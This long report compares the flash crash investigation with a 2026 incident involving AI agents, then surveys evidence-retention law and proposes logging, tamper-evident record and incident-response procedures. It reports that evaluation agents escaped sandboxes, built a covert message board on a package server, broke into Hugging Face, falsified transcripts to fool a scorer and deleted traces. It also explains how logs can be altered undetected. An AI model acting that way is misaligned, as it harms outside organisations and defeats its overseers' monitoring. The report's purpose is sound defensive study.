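The 2010 report contained no accusation of manipulation. An analyst quoted in WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* concluded from it that "there was no market manipulation". In 2015 the CFTC and the US Department of Justice accused Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London, of contributing to the crash by spoofing. Spoofing means placing orders that the trader intends to cancel, to give a false impression of supply or demand. The agencies alleged that Sarao repeatedly placed large offers to sell E-minis a little above the market price, where they were unlikely to be filled.

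The early investigation was not well suited to finding spoofing because CFTC staff had started with the ten largest buyers and ten largest sellers, and a spoofer's most important orders never become trades. To find those orders, investigators need the order book, which lists the offers to buy and sell that are still open. The 2010 report gave summary figures for the order book, but Aldrich and colleagues say these do not accurately show the imbalance Sarao was accused of creating.

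Aldrich and colleagues therefore examined the ten best prices on each side of the E-mini's order book at millisecond resolution. They found a growing excess of offers to sell in the hour before the crash, but only at prices some distance from the current market price, which fits the accusation against Sarao. They then tested whether such an excess predicted later price changes on several sample days, and found little or no effect. They concluded that Sarao's orders probably did not cause the crash and that the regulators' original explanation was sufficient.

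This is good evidence that spoofing of this kind does little on most days, but weaker evidence about May 6, because traders in a market already short of buyers may react to orders they would normally ignore. Aldrich and colleagues accept that some programs could have been watching those distant offers, a possibility that "cannot be disproven ex-post". They add that even if the crash would not have happened without Sarao, he could not have foreseen it. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in November 2016. His plea established that he broke the law, but not how much his orders affected prices that afternoon.

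The recovery also has competing explanations. The regulators pointed to the five-second pause in E-mini trading, after which the E-mini rebounded. Aldrich and colleagues noticed that late trades began to be labeled as delayed when the delay in the public data feed reached 90 seconds, and that prices recovered immediately afterwards. Traders might have returned because they could once again tell which prices were current. The label appeared shortly after the pause, so it is hard to separate the two effects using one afternoon's records, and the pause may have been needed before the feed could be corrected. Earlier pauses might help researchers separate them, since the same safeguard had stopped E-mini trading several times in the previous few years. If prices usually rebounded after those pauses without any change in the data feed, the regulators' explanation would be stronger.

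### What a simulated crash can show

Aldrich and colleagues write that the circumstances of the crash "cannot be replicated", because analysts do not have the rules the trading programs followed and cannot reproduce the decisions of the human traders. The researchers instead built an agent-based simulation, in which simple programs called agents trade by rules the researcher chooses, and their trades set the price.

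Their model includes fundamental traders, who buy and sell based on what they think shares are worth, and high-frequency traders, who accept others' offers. In the model, a large sale in an already unsettled market can cause a crash without any news about companies or the economy. Once the fundamental traders leave, prices can briefly move far from any reasonable value. The chance of another crash depends on the ratio of high-frequency to fundamental traders.

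The simulation shows that the regulators' explanation could work, a point their report had left somewhat vague. But Aldrich and colleagues designed the simulation to be consistent with the records of May 6, and they acknowledge that other explanations could fit those records too.

Different causes can produce the same price chart, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the size of a price fall depends only on how many contracts sellers can't sell at the current price. In one simulation, a single fund offers 75,000 contracts and there are buyers for 50,000. In another, ordinary sellers offer 45,000, but nervous buyers have withdrawn and those who remain will take only 20,000. Both simulations leave 25,000 contracts unsold, so their price charts are the same. A limit on large sales would prevent only the first crash. Investigators could tell the two apart by looking at the orders,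 because buyers withdraw only in the second.

### The Consolidated Audit Trail

In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges and the brokers' regulator to build a single database, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). It records when a broker receives an order, where the order goes, and whether anyone changes, cancels or fills it. Each firm that handles the order reports an identifier, which the database uses to link the records into one history. The older system that regulators still use to request data from brokers covers only completed trades, so it can't show spoofing by itself.

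The CAT's rules require exchanges to keep the clocks for their automated systems within 100 microseconds of official US time, and brokers within 50 milliseconds. Two brokers' clocks can therefore differ by up to 100 milliseconds, which is a long time for a high-frequency program. The linked identifiers can be used to put the events of a single order in sequence, because a broker must have sent the order before an exchange received it, but not to determine which of two unrelated orders came first.

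The SEC approved the detailed plan in 2016, and the exchanges reported the system complete in July 2024, 14 years after the crash. In 2016 the SEC expected the system to cost about $55.8 million a year to run, but the first budget for 2025 was over $248 million, and the 2026 budget is about $156 million. One reason for the higher cost is the amount of trading. The plan assumed about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the CAT took in 154 trillion events in 2024.

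The other main objection has been privacy. SIFMA, a trade association for securities firms, complained in *Government in the Dark* (2024) that the database held personal information on every investor in US shares and listed options, whether or not they were suspected of anything. In 2020 the SEC dropped the requirement to collect social security numbers, and in 2025 it did the same for the names and addresses of US individuals. In January 2026 it approved an amendment that ended the collection of customer information altogether. Regulators can still follow one customer's orders across brokers using a coded identifier, but they must ask a broker who that customer is.

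The CAT's future is uncertain. A federal appeals court struck down its funding arrangement in July 2025, and in March 2026 the SEC approved cost cuts that include keeping data for less time, according to XBRL International's *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to consolidated audit trail* (2026). In April the SEC opened a review of the whole system. Accounting Today's *SEC weighs direct funding of consolidated audit trail* reports that the agency has also considered paying for the database itself.

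The CAT covers shares and listed options but not futures. If May 6 happened again, investigators would have a much better record of what happened to shares, but they would still have to match it with separate records for E-mini futures, where the fall seems to have started. They would also still lack the trading programs' rules, because the CAT records only what the programs did.

### How far the comparison with AI agents goes

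The trading programs of 2010 affected one another mainly through orders and prices, which have a fixed format and a clear meaning. Language-model agents send one another requests, arguments and encouragement, which investigators have to interpret even when the record is complete. But that record may also include the agents' chains of thought. METR could read the reasons agents gave for attacking Hugging Face, while researchers studying the flash crash had to infer traders' aims from their orders.

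The programs and traders active on May 6 belonged to hundreds of firms, which kept their strategies secret, so no single organisation could have rerun the market. OpenAI, by contrast, ran all the agents on its message board and holds their models' weights, so it could in principle run a similar population again. However, a conventional trading program would be easier to re-execute than a language model if a firm had kept its code and inputs.

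Researchers could also compare the flash crash with ordinary days. Kirilenko and colleagues used the three days before the crash, and Aldrich and colleagues used a busy day from the following year. Outside investigators of the July 2026 incident have no similar baseline.

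## What laws and company commitments require to be kept

US stock exchanges and brokers must keep linked records of every order, but AI laws are much vaguer about what developers must record about their agents. The European Union's AI Act has rules on logs and serious incidents, but most of these rules apply to products on the market. OpenAI's July 2026 evaluation was internal, and most of the attacking agents ran on an unreleased model.

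The last column of the table shows whether each rule would likely have required OpenAI to keep the agents' transcripts, the state of the package server and the research model. These answers are interpretations, because the rules use more general wording.

| Rule | Applies from | Deadline for a first report | Records it covers | Would it have protected the July evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | December 2027 or August 2028 | None in Articles 12 and 19; "immediately" for deployers | Automatic logs, at least six months | No |
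| AI Act, Article 73 | August 2026 | 2, 10 or 15 days | No fixed period | No |
| AI Act, Article 55 | August 2025 | "Without undue delay" | Documentation of serious incidents | At most a description of events |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | August 2025 | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Incident documentation, five years | Perhaps some transcripts |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Unredacted safety documents, five years | No |

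### Logs under the AI Act

The Act's logging rules cover high-risk AI systems. These are mainly systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and biometric identification, and safety components of products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it in use (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification: when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who checked the result. Other high-risk systems could probably comply without storing a chain of thought or the contents of a shared server.

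Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop a system and put it on the market, to keep these logs for at least six months. *Article 26*, as published by the European Commission, sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. Both duties cover only logs that the provider or deployer controls, and other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period.

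None of these three articles was in force in July 2026. The Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them to December 2, 2027 for Annex III systems and August 2, 2028 for Annex I systems. Most systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. An agent that attacks practice targets for a benchmark doesn't obviously belong in either annex.

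Six months is also short compared with the time regulators have to act. The Omnibus gives the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, up to five years after an infringement to use its new powers over the systems it supervises. A company could lawfully delete a log and be investigated four years later over the events it recorded.

### Changing a system after an incident

Article 73 comes closer to protecting evidence. A provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 if someone has died. The limit is two days for a widespread infringement or for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report can be incomplete.

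The provider must then investigate. Paragraph 6 of the European Commission's *Article 73* requires it to inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes. This gives evidence limited protection, because the provider only has to give notice. The paragraph does not require it to wait for permission or make a copy before changing the system.

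It is also unclear whether the paragraph covers urgent repairs, since the text refers to investigations that alter a system. The law firm Latham & Watkins says the Commission's draft guidance prohibits unannounced changes "during the investigation", which could include repairs. A company trying to stop an attack would need to know whether repairs are covered.

The phrase "AI system concerned" leaves another gap. Much of the evidence in July was on a package server, which is ordinary software. OpenAI disabled parts of that server and reinstalled compromised machines, which may not count as altering an AI system under the Act. A regulator could argue that the server had become part of the AI system because agents depended on it to communicate, but the text doesn't settle this.

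The Omnibus kept Article 73's original start date of August 2, 2026, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* also gives. However, it postponed other rules, including those that classify systems as high-risk. The reporting duty is therefore formally in force, but arguably has no high-risk systems to apply to until December 2027.

### Whether the Act covers an internal evaluation

Article 2 of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development on an AI model before it goes on the market. This exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", as the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Article 2 separately excludes models developed and put into service only for scientific research and development.

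The July evaluation probably did not meet that exception, even after agents broke into Hugging Face, because the Act uses the phrase for testing that a company sets up outside a laboratory or simulated environment, and OpenAI had meant its agents to stay in sandboxes. A company that deliberately gave its agents open internet access, as AISI did, would find it harder to rely on the exclusion.

The two models in the attack may also have had different legal status. OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 Sol to the public but had not put the internal research model on the market. If Sol was on the EU market by July 7, tests of it no longer took place "prior to" its release. The Act's duties could then apply only to the roughly 5% of attackers that ran on Sol, although all the attackers used the same message board.

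A company that uses a model in its own product or service can sometimes legally count as having put it on the market. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product and do not affect people's rights, but the exception does not cover models with systemic risk. Even for those models, the company must first have made the system available or put it into service. Putting a system into service for the company's own use means using it "in the Union" for its intended purpose, so an evaluation run elsewhere probably would not qualify.

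### Serious incidents with general-purpose models

General-purpose models with systemic risk have separate rules. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a threshold the European Commission says is under review. Under Article 55, the provider must "keep track of, document, and report" relevant information about serious incidents to the AI Office. This duty has applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not fine providers for breaking it until a year later.

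The Act defines a serious incident by its result: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The attack on Hugging Face does not clearly meet any of these criteria. The strongest argument for including it would probably be that it breached data protection rights, if the customer datasets that agents accessed contained Europeans' personal data.

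The European Commission (2025) left Article 55 out of its draft guidance on reporting incidents with high-risk systems. The voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, gives more detail. As published in July 2025, the Code allows five days for a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach, a category that fits the July attack better than the Act's list does. Signatories also agree to analyze the cause of an incident, including the model outputs that led to it and the inputs behind those outputs.

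Signatories keep documentation of the information they gather for this purpose for at least five years. OpenAI could not have written such an analysis without reading transcripts, so there is a reasonable case that it would have to keep the ones it relied on. The case is weaker for transcripts nobody had read. That would have been a serious limitation in July, when only about a quarter of the messages about the attack came from agents whose transcripts were in the first set. The Code's retention rule also does not clearly require keeping a copy of the server or the model's weights.

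The Omnibus gave the AI Office a stronger power over AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The AI Office can order the company to retain all data and documents that the Office considers necessary to check compliance. The order could cover transcripts, server storage and training records, and the company can be fined for ignoring it. But the AI Office must know that something has happened before it can issue an order, and the power exists only to enforce the Act, so it may not extend to tests that the Act excludes. The Omnibus took effect on July 27, two weeks after the attack ended.

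### American state laws and lawsuits

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, even if the developer uses them only internally, so it could have applied to the internal research model. The law requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

Most kinds of critical safety incident involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. In the remaining kind, which is the most relevant to July, a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law makes an exception for tests designed to bring out such deception. ExploitGym tests hacking, so the exception may not cover agents that falsified their transcripts to fool its scorer. But SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people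 or cause over $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI could argue that the falsified transcripts didn't show a materially higher risk of that kind.

Even if the incident was reportable, SB 53 as signed in 2025 has no rule about keeping transcripts. Its five-year retention rule requires a developer that publishes a redacted safety document to keep the full version.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 had stricter record-keeping rules than California's SB 53. It would have required developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the procedure, and to keep those records for as long as the model was deployed plus five years. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring much of it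 closer to SB 53, so the earlier text may not reflect developers' final duties. Being able to repeat a test would still be useful to investigators, but it doesn't replace having the records of a particular run.

Ordinary litigation rules may protect more evidence than any of these AI laws. In US federal courts, a party that reasonably expects a lawsuit must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant electronic records, and a judge can penalize it for losing them. OpenAI had good reason to expect claims once it learned on July 20 that its agents had broken into another company. By then, container resets had erased parts of some transcripts.

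### Promises to preserve model weights

A voluntary promise provides some of the missing protection for models. *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025) commits Anthropic to keeping the weights of all publicly released models, and of models "deployed for significant internal use moving forward", for at least as long as the company exists.

Anthropic made its model deprecation commitments because it was concerned that models might misbehave to avoid replacement, that users lose models they value, and that models might have interests of their own. It also wanted researchers to be able to study older models. That last reason is the closest to investigating incidents, and the others have little to do with it. Anthropic interviews each model before retirement and keeps the transcript with its analysis. Claude Opus 3, retired on January 5, 2026, was the first to go through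 the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

The promise is less clear for internal models. Anthropic does not define "significant" use, and "moving forward" seems to exclude internal models that it had stopped using before November 2025. A model that staff tested for only a few days might not qualify, even if it caused an incident. Anthropic also does not mention training checkpoints, which investigators would need to find out when a model acquired a tendency. Keeping the weights does not guarantee that outsiders can use them or that Anthropic will keep the harness and serving software used with them.

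The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, welcomed Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights as going beyond anything he had seen at other AI laboratories. This is one observer's impression from 2025, so it is weak evidence that no other company has made a similar promise. OpenAI locked away the internal research model's weights after the July attack, but this was a response to one incident and does not commit the company to keeping future models.

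### How Anthropic found incidents from April

Old transcripts proved valuable to Anthropic when it began reviewing its cyber evaluations on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic was looking for cases in which Claude models had reached the internet from environments that should have been closed. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reports that the review covered 141,006 runs in which a model could have gained internet access.

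The review found three incidents in six runs, the earliest from April. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company, whose web address matched the name of a fictional target. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. In the sixth, an internal research test model scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application, and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

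Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the first day of the review and had identified all three incidents by the second. It told the affected organisations on July 27. The two it managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins, which might never have been discovered without the transcripts.

The speed suggests that software did most of the searching. Reading 141,006 transcripts at five minutes each would take one person nearly six years of full-time work. Anthropic calls the work a transcript review and says it plans to improve its investigation tools, but it does not explain what the search looked for or how often it would miss a real case. There may therefore have been more incidents than the three it found.

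Anthropic has not published how long it keeps evaluation transcripts. If it had deleted them after 30 days, the April records would have been gone when the review began. A 90-day limit would have deleted everything from before April 24. The AI Act's six-month minimum would have been enough, but only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look in July. If the disclosure had come in November, Anthropic could have deleted its April transcripts under a six-month rule before anyone had a reason to search them.

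Keeping only a sample of transcripts would have been a poor substitute for keeping them all. If Anthropic had kept a random 10% of its runs, it would have had a 47% chance of keeping at least one of the six relevant transcripts, but only about a 0.3% chance of keeping evidence of all three incidents, because two of them each occurred in a single run. A multi-agent incident would be even harder to recover from a sample, since investigators would also need the other agents' transcripts.

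Transcripts alone may not show investigators which runs could have reached the internet and need to be searched. Anthropic's prompts told the models that they had no internet access, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside company that provided the evaluation environments, knew that this was wrong. Investigators therefore also need records of how each environment was configured, or logs of its network traffic. When a partner runs the environment, the partner may hold some of those records. A rule that covers only logs under a developer's control could then protect the transcript but let the partner delete its records.

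Anthropic was also discussing an outside review with METR that would include all the transcripts and "sampling access to the relevant models". METR could then ask the models new questions or test them in similar situations, which it could not do with OpenAI's research model.

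## What laboratories can record, preserve and re-run

The law leaves most decisions about what to record and preserve to the laboratories, so investigators depend on what engineers chose to save before the incident. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) starts from the possible causes of an incident and identifies the records that could reveal them.

Ezell and colleagues sort causes into three groups. System factors are the parts of an agent that stay the same from one use to the next, such as its training, system prompt and harness. Contextual factors are the task, the tools and the information the agent comes across. Cognitive errors are visible failures to notice something, understand it, choose well or carry out an action. They use the term "cognitive errors" without assuming that agents think as people do.

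The July 2026 attack had causes in every group, from the research model's training to the agents' mistaken belief about the scorer. Transcripts reveal little about training, so a laboratory that keeps only transcripts can investigate only some of the causes.

Ezell and colleagues therefore ask developers to keep much more, including the inputs and outputs of every component, chains of thought, the exact model version and settings, a log of what changed in each new version, and the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it. They propose that developers keep complete logs for a default period, and longer if an investigation becomes necessary. As an example, they cite Anthropic's policy in 2025 of storing inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a detected breach of its usage rules.

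As with Anthropic's April runs, an extension helps only if somebody notices the problem in time. By July 20, when OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, a 30-day rule would already have deleted the notes that agents left in May.

The proposal also has a gap for incidents among several agents, because its list doesn't include which agents read a message. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem in *Auditable Agents*, in which one agent gives a task to another and the log shows only the second agent's action. They also prove that if a question depends on a field nobody recorded, no number of other log entries can answer it. A laboratory that doesn't record which agents read each message therefore can't establish from its logs whether an agent copied a technique or invented it.

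Few laboratories have published evidence of how well such proposals work. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) calls incident analysis in AI safety "nascent". The procedure below draws on these proposals, older guidance on digital evidence, and the problems investigators met in July.

### Before the run: a manifest

A run manifest is a file that describes everything a laboratory is about to start. Engineers should write it before launch and add later changes as new entries, without overwriting the old ones.

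| Part of the manifest | What to record | Question about July 2026 it could help answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact checkpoint, and where earlier checkpoints are | When did the model start building message boards? |
| Harness and prompts | Code version, system prompt and task instructions | What had OpenAI told the agents about scoring? |
| Sampling and serving | Temperature, seeds, serving software and type of GPU | Could OpenAI re-execute one agent's run exactly? |
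| Tasks and scorer | Every task, its past results and the scorer's code | Which tasks had no known solution? |
| Population | Number of agents for each model and task, with launch times | Was GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to join the board? |
| Budgets | Each agent's limits, and every rule for ending a run early | Could a shared limit explain the stop at 01:30 on July 12? |
| Environment | Software versions, network rules and starting contents of shared services | Did agents find old messages or start from nothing? |

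Laboratories should keep manifests even for runs in which nothing went wrong, because without them nobody can calculate how often similar runs lead to an incident. Manifests also need little storage. At an assumed 100 kilobytes each, 10,000 of them would take up one gigabyte.

A manifest should describe the environment's actual settings, because they can differ from the intended ones. Anthropic learned this when it found that its supposedly closed evaluations had internet access. Before the agents start, a short program could try to reach an outside address from every sandbox and save the result. This would catch a configuration mistake, but not a flaw that agents discover later.

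### During the run: who saw what, and when

The harness should record the time of every action as it happens. Otherwise investigators have to estimate the times afterwards, as METR did. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites guidance that records should be created as events happen, not pieced together after the work is finished. Under this guidance, records should also include the agent's identity, the person who authorised the action, the data involved and the result of any policy check.

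Investigators also need identifiers that connect one record to another. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (2026), a study of how investigators use agents' logs, points out that an investigator can correctly guess a connection that the evidence doesn't show. It recommends keeping each record's content together with the identifiers needed to check the connection.

Messages are harder to record on an unsanctioned channel, because no software labels them as messages. The package server stored the July messages as directory names. A laboratory therefore has to log every read and write on a shared service and give each agent its own credential, so that the log shows which agent made each request. The log must also include the service's responses, because one request for a list of directories could show an agent hundreds of messages, and the request alone would not reveal which ones.

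If every message passes through one server, the server can number all reads and writes in order. When agents use several servers whose clocks disagree, investigators can use logical clocks, which count events instead of seconds. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport introduced the basic method in 1978. Each agent has a counter that starts at zero and goes up by one whenever the agent does something. Each message carries its writer's count. When an agent reads a message, it sets its counter to one more than the higher of its own count and the message's count.

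Suppose agent A posts message 1. Agent B reads it and posts message 2. Agent C, which has read nothing, posts message 3.

| Event | Single counter | Separate counts for A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| A posts message 1 | 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| B reads message 1 | 2 | 1, 1, 0 |
| B posts message 2 | 3 | 1, 2, 0 |
| C posts message 3 | 1 | 0, 0, 1 |

With the single counter, a message always has a higher number than any message that could have influenced it, but not every lower-numbered message could have influenced it. For example, message 3 has a lower number than message 2, but C may have posted message 3 an hour later.

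Keeping a separate count for each agent, a method known as a vector clock, removes this ambiguity. Every count for message 1 is less than or equal to the matching count for message 2, so A's message could have influenced B's. Messages 2 and 3 each have at least one count higher than the other's, so neither writer could have seen the other's message through the logged channels before writing its own. For 1,200 agents, a set of counts takes 4.8 kilobytes at four bytes per count. Attaching a set to each of 70,000 messages and files would take about 336 megabytes.

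Logging software can calculate the counters from the reads and writes, so the agents don't have to maintain them. The counters show only that influence was possible, because an agent can read a technique and ignore it, or learn it through an outside website that the laboratory doesn't log.

### Logs that agents cannot rewrite

Agents in July tried to alter their own records, so a laboratory also needs to know whether anyone has changed a log. A common method is a hash chain. A hash function turns data of any length into a short code, and nobody can feasibly find different data with the same code. Each new code in the chain depends on the previous code and the new record:

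h_i = H(h_(i−1), record_i)

If someone edits a record, its code changes, and so does the code of every later record. An intruder who controls the log could recalculate the codes after the edit, or delete the last few records and leave a shorter but valid chain. The laboratory therefore has to send the latest code regularly to a place the intruder can't reach.

A hash chain can't show that a record was true when the software wrote it. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by making a coding agent's harness leave out one of the model's replies in 14 runs and invent a sentence in 14 others. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs. Digital signatures have the same limit, because they show who signed a record, not whether it is accurate.

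Logs can also be incomplete even when no one has tampered with them. When a model sent several tool calls at once, SWE-agent, a widely used harness, rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found that rejected replies were missing from the records of 19 of 28 runs, although each record looked complete. In all 16 agent frameworks they examined, only the harness wrote the record.

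Careful reading does not reliably detect altered records. Dai and colleagues made small, plausible changes to 115 records and asked three models to spot the altered ones. One model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the unaltered ones. Another caught 85% but also flagged 42% of the unaltered records. Groups of three people, deciding by majority, caught 37%. METR's AI analysts may therefore have missed subtle alterations in the July transcripts.

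Comparing two independent records worked much better. Dai and colleagues had the sandbox keep its own log, outside the harness, of what passed between the harness and the model. Comparing the logs exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records, in runs with a model they had not used before and with rules fixed in advance. The 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is about 90% to nearly 100%, and by the rule of three the false-alarm rate is probably below 4%. These were single-agent coding runs lasting at most seven minutes, and the researchers made the alterations themselves. Agents that spend days looking for a way around the second log would be a harder test.

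The second log also has to be stored where the agents can't reach it. OpenAI reports that on July 9 an agent gained full control of the virtual machine that contained its sandbox. The agent could have altered any log kept on that machine. A safer design immediately sends each record to a separate store that accepts new entries but no changes, and gives the agents no credentials for it. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current incident response guide from the US standards agency NIST, similarly recommends constantly transferring logs to a small number of log servers.

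Logging is unlikely to slow a single agent much. Nian and colleagues measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for software that checks an action before it runs and writes a tamper-evident record. If each action took that long to log, 10,000 actions would add about 83 seconds to a run that might last days. Logging a whole population of agents could be a bigger problem. On July 4, agents' requests brought down OpenAI's package server, and a log of all such requests has to handle the same traffic. If the log falls behind, the laboratory should pause the agents until it catches up.

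Common formats would make it easier to combine logs from different companies. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a format with a hash chain and optional signatures, and *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes another for agents' messages. Both are individual submissions to the IETF, an internet standards body, which has not adopted them as standards. Another draft on the IETF website comes closer to what a multi-agent investigation needs, because it would link each action to the user's intent and to the agent that delegated the work. A further IETF draft has the log's operator sign each entry so that an agent can't forge its own history, though outsiders still have to trust the operator.

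### How much storage this takes

The figures below are assumptions for a population of 30,000 agents that run for three days, each with a 10-gigabyte disk and a transcript of five million tokens.

| What the laboratory keeps | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| All transcripts | 30,000 × 5 million tokens × 4 bytes | 600 GB |
| One full disk image per agent | 30,000 × 10 GB | 300 TB |
| A full disk image per agent every hour | 30,000 × 72 × 10 GB | 21,600 TB |
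| Only the changes to each disk every hour | 30,000 × 72 × 10 MB | 21.6 TB |

One disk image per agent takes 500 times as much space as the transcripts. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, the transcripts would cost $12 a month and the single images $6,000. Hourly full images would cost $432,000 a month. Storing only each hour's changes would cost about $430 a month, plus the cost of the starting image, which the agents can share. That figure depends on how much each agent writes to its disk, and the assumed 10 megabytes an hour may be too low for agents that download large programs.

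Storing transcripts is therefore cheap enough that a laboratory has little reason to keep only a sample. Having AI models analyse all 30,000, however, would cost $9 million at METR's rate of about $300 per transcript.

Full snapshots make sense at selected moments. Software could save an agent's disk and memory when the agent first writes something unusual to a shared service, contacts an unexpected address or uses a credential that the laboratory did not give it. In July, the first of these triggers could have captured the founder of the main board seven hours before its first message, providing a good starting point for a counterfactual replay. A replay would also need the server's state, but copying one shared server takes few resources compared with copying 30,000 sandboxes, so hourly copies are reasonable.

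Engineers who select moments in advance can only choose triggers for conduct they expect. A random sample covers some of the conduct they don't expect. Snapshots of 1% of the agents would take 3 terabytes but would have only a 1% chance of including a particular agent, such as the founder.

Laboratories should also keep snapshots for well over a week, because twelve days passed between the founder's first message and the day OpenAI connected its agents to the attack.

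### When someone discovers an incident

The first step is to turn off container resets and scheduled deletion. This takes little time and loses nothing. Staff can then collect evidence in order of volatility, which means starting with whatever is likely to disappear soonest. Brezinski and Killalea (2002), in *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving*, put a computer's memory before its temporary files, then its disk, its remote logs and finally its archives. For a population of agents, the order might look like this:

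1. The memory of running agents and shared servers, which a restart would erase.
2. Sandbox disks and temporary files, which a reset could return to an earlier state.
3. Stored data on shared servers, which agents may still be able to edit.
4. Files and accounts on outside services, whose owners may delete them unless the laboratory asks for a copy.
5. Transcripts and logs in the separate store.
6. Model weights, harness code and manifests.

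Brezinski and Killalea also warn investigators not to trust the programs on a compromised machine, because an intruder may have changed them. They recommend collecting all the evidence before analysing it, and working on a second copy so that the original stays untouched.

Shutting machines down stops the agents but destroys whatever is in memory, while leaving them running may let an attack continue. Brezinski and Killalea advise against shutting down until evidence collection is complete, but their guide is mainly about preserving evidence. Nelson and colleagues also consider the harm that delay can cause, warning that an intruder may gain more access or break into other systems while staff watch. They tell teams to consult the legal department before choosing to wait.

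Freezing the agents avoids much of this conflict. A frozen program stops running, but its memory stays in place for staff to copy. Freezing must come before copying, because hundreds of agents could do a lot of damage during a large copy. Even at an assumed 100 gigabytes a second, copying 300 terabytes would take 50 minutes.

A workable rule is to decide by whether agents can still reach anyone outside the laboratory:

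- If they can, or if nobody is sure, staff should cut all outside connections immediately, even if this loses evidence. They should then freeze the agents and servers, copy them in the order above and only then make repairs.
- If they can't, staff should freeze everything first and copy it before changing anything else.
- Staff should let agents keep running for observation only in an environment that engineers have confirmed is closed, with a time limit and a named person responsible for stopping them.

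Under this rule, OpenAI's responders would have stopped the evaluation on June 27, because agents were already using the package server to get around network limits. The rule would sometimes stop harmless runs and waste computing time, but that is easier to accept than another break-in, especially if staff can resume the frozen agents.

Cutting the network connection can put evidence at risk. Brezinski and Killalea warn that an intruder may have installed software that wipes a machine when it loses contact with the network. An agent could also notice the loss and react. METR describes one agent that lost access to Hugging Face's systems on July 13, assumed the fault was temporary and decided to wait. Other agents, however, had tried to delete traces of their work. Freezing the agents within seconds of the disconnection would leave them little time to delete evidence.

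Staff need to work out these procedures before an attack. Nelson and colleagues note that containment is easier and faster when a team already has criteria and procedures in place. A laboratory could rehearse by starting 1,000 agents on harmless tasks, freezing them without notice and checking whether it can restore the whole group.

### Keeping the evidence and running it again

The chain of custody starts with the first copy. Staff should record who made it, exactly when and how, then everyone who handles it and every time it changes hands. Brezinski and Killalea also ask investigators to record how far each machine's clock was from the correct time. If staff calculate a hash of each copy immediately, anyone can check later that the copy has not changed. Giving the hash to an outside body prevents the laboratory from replacing the evidence later without detection, and the hash reveals nothing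 about the contents.

Before re-running an incident, investigators should write down what would count as reproducing it. Ezell and colleagues say that re-simulating an incident could require the same model version and runtime environment, but give no test for whether the re-simulation worked. Without one, investigators could run 30,000 agents, find some kind of misconduct and call it a reproduction.

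A criterion for reproducing the July incident might require that at least 50 agents post on an unsanctioned channel within three hours of its first message, and that a group of agents attack a stand-in for Hugging Face within four days of launch. Both limits are close to what happened. Investigators should report the result for each part separately, since a run that produced the channel but no attack would be a partial reproduction. They should also fix the number of runs in advance, so that they don't continue until they get the result they expect.

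Re-runs should begin with small groups of agents in a closed environment, with stand-ins for outside services and no working credentials. After each stage, engineers should check for attempted escapes before adding more agents.

| Stage | Setup | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Single agents, each with its own server, repeated many times | How often an agent tries to leave a message |
| 2 | Single agents that can find a ready-made board | How often an agent joins, and what it agrees to do |
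| 3 | Groups of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents | Whether channels form, and how group size changes them |
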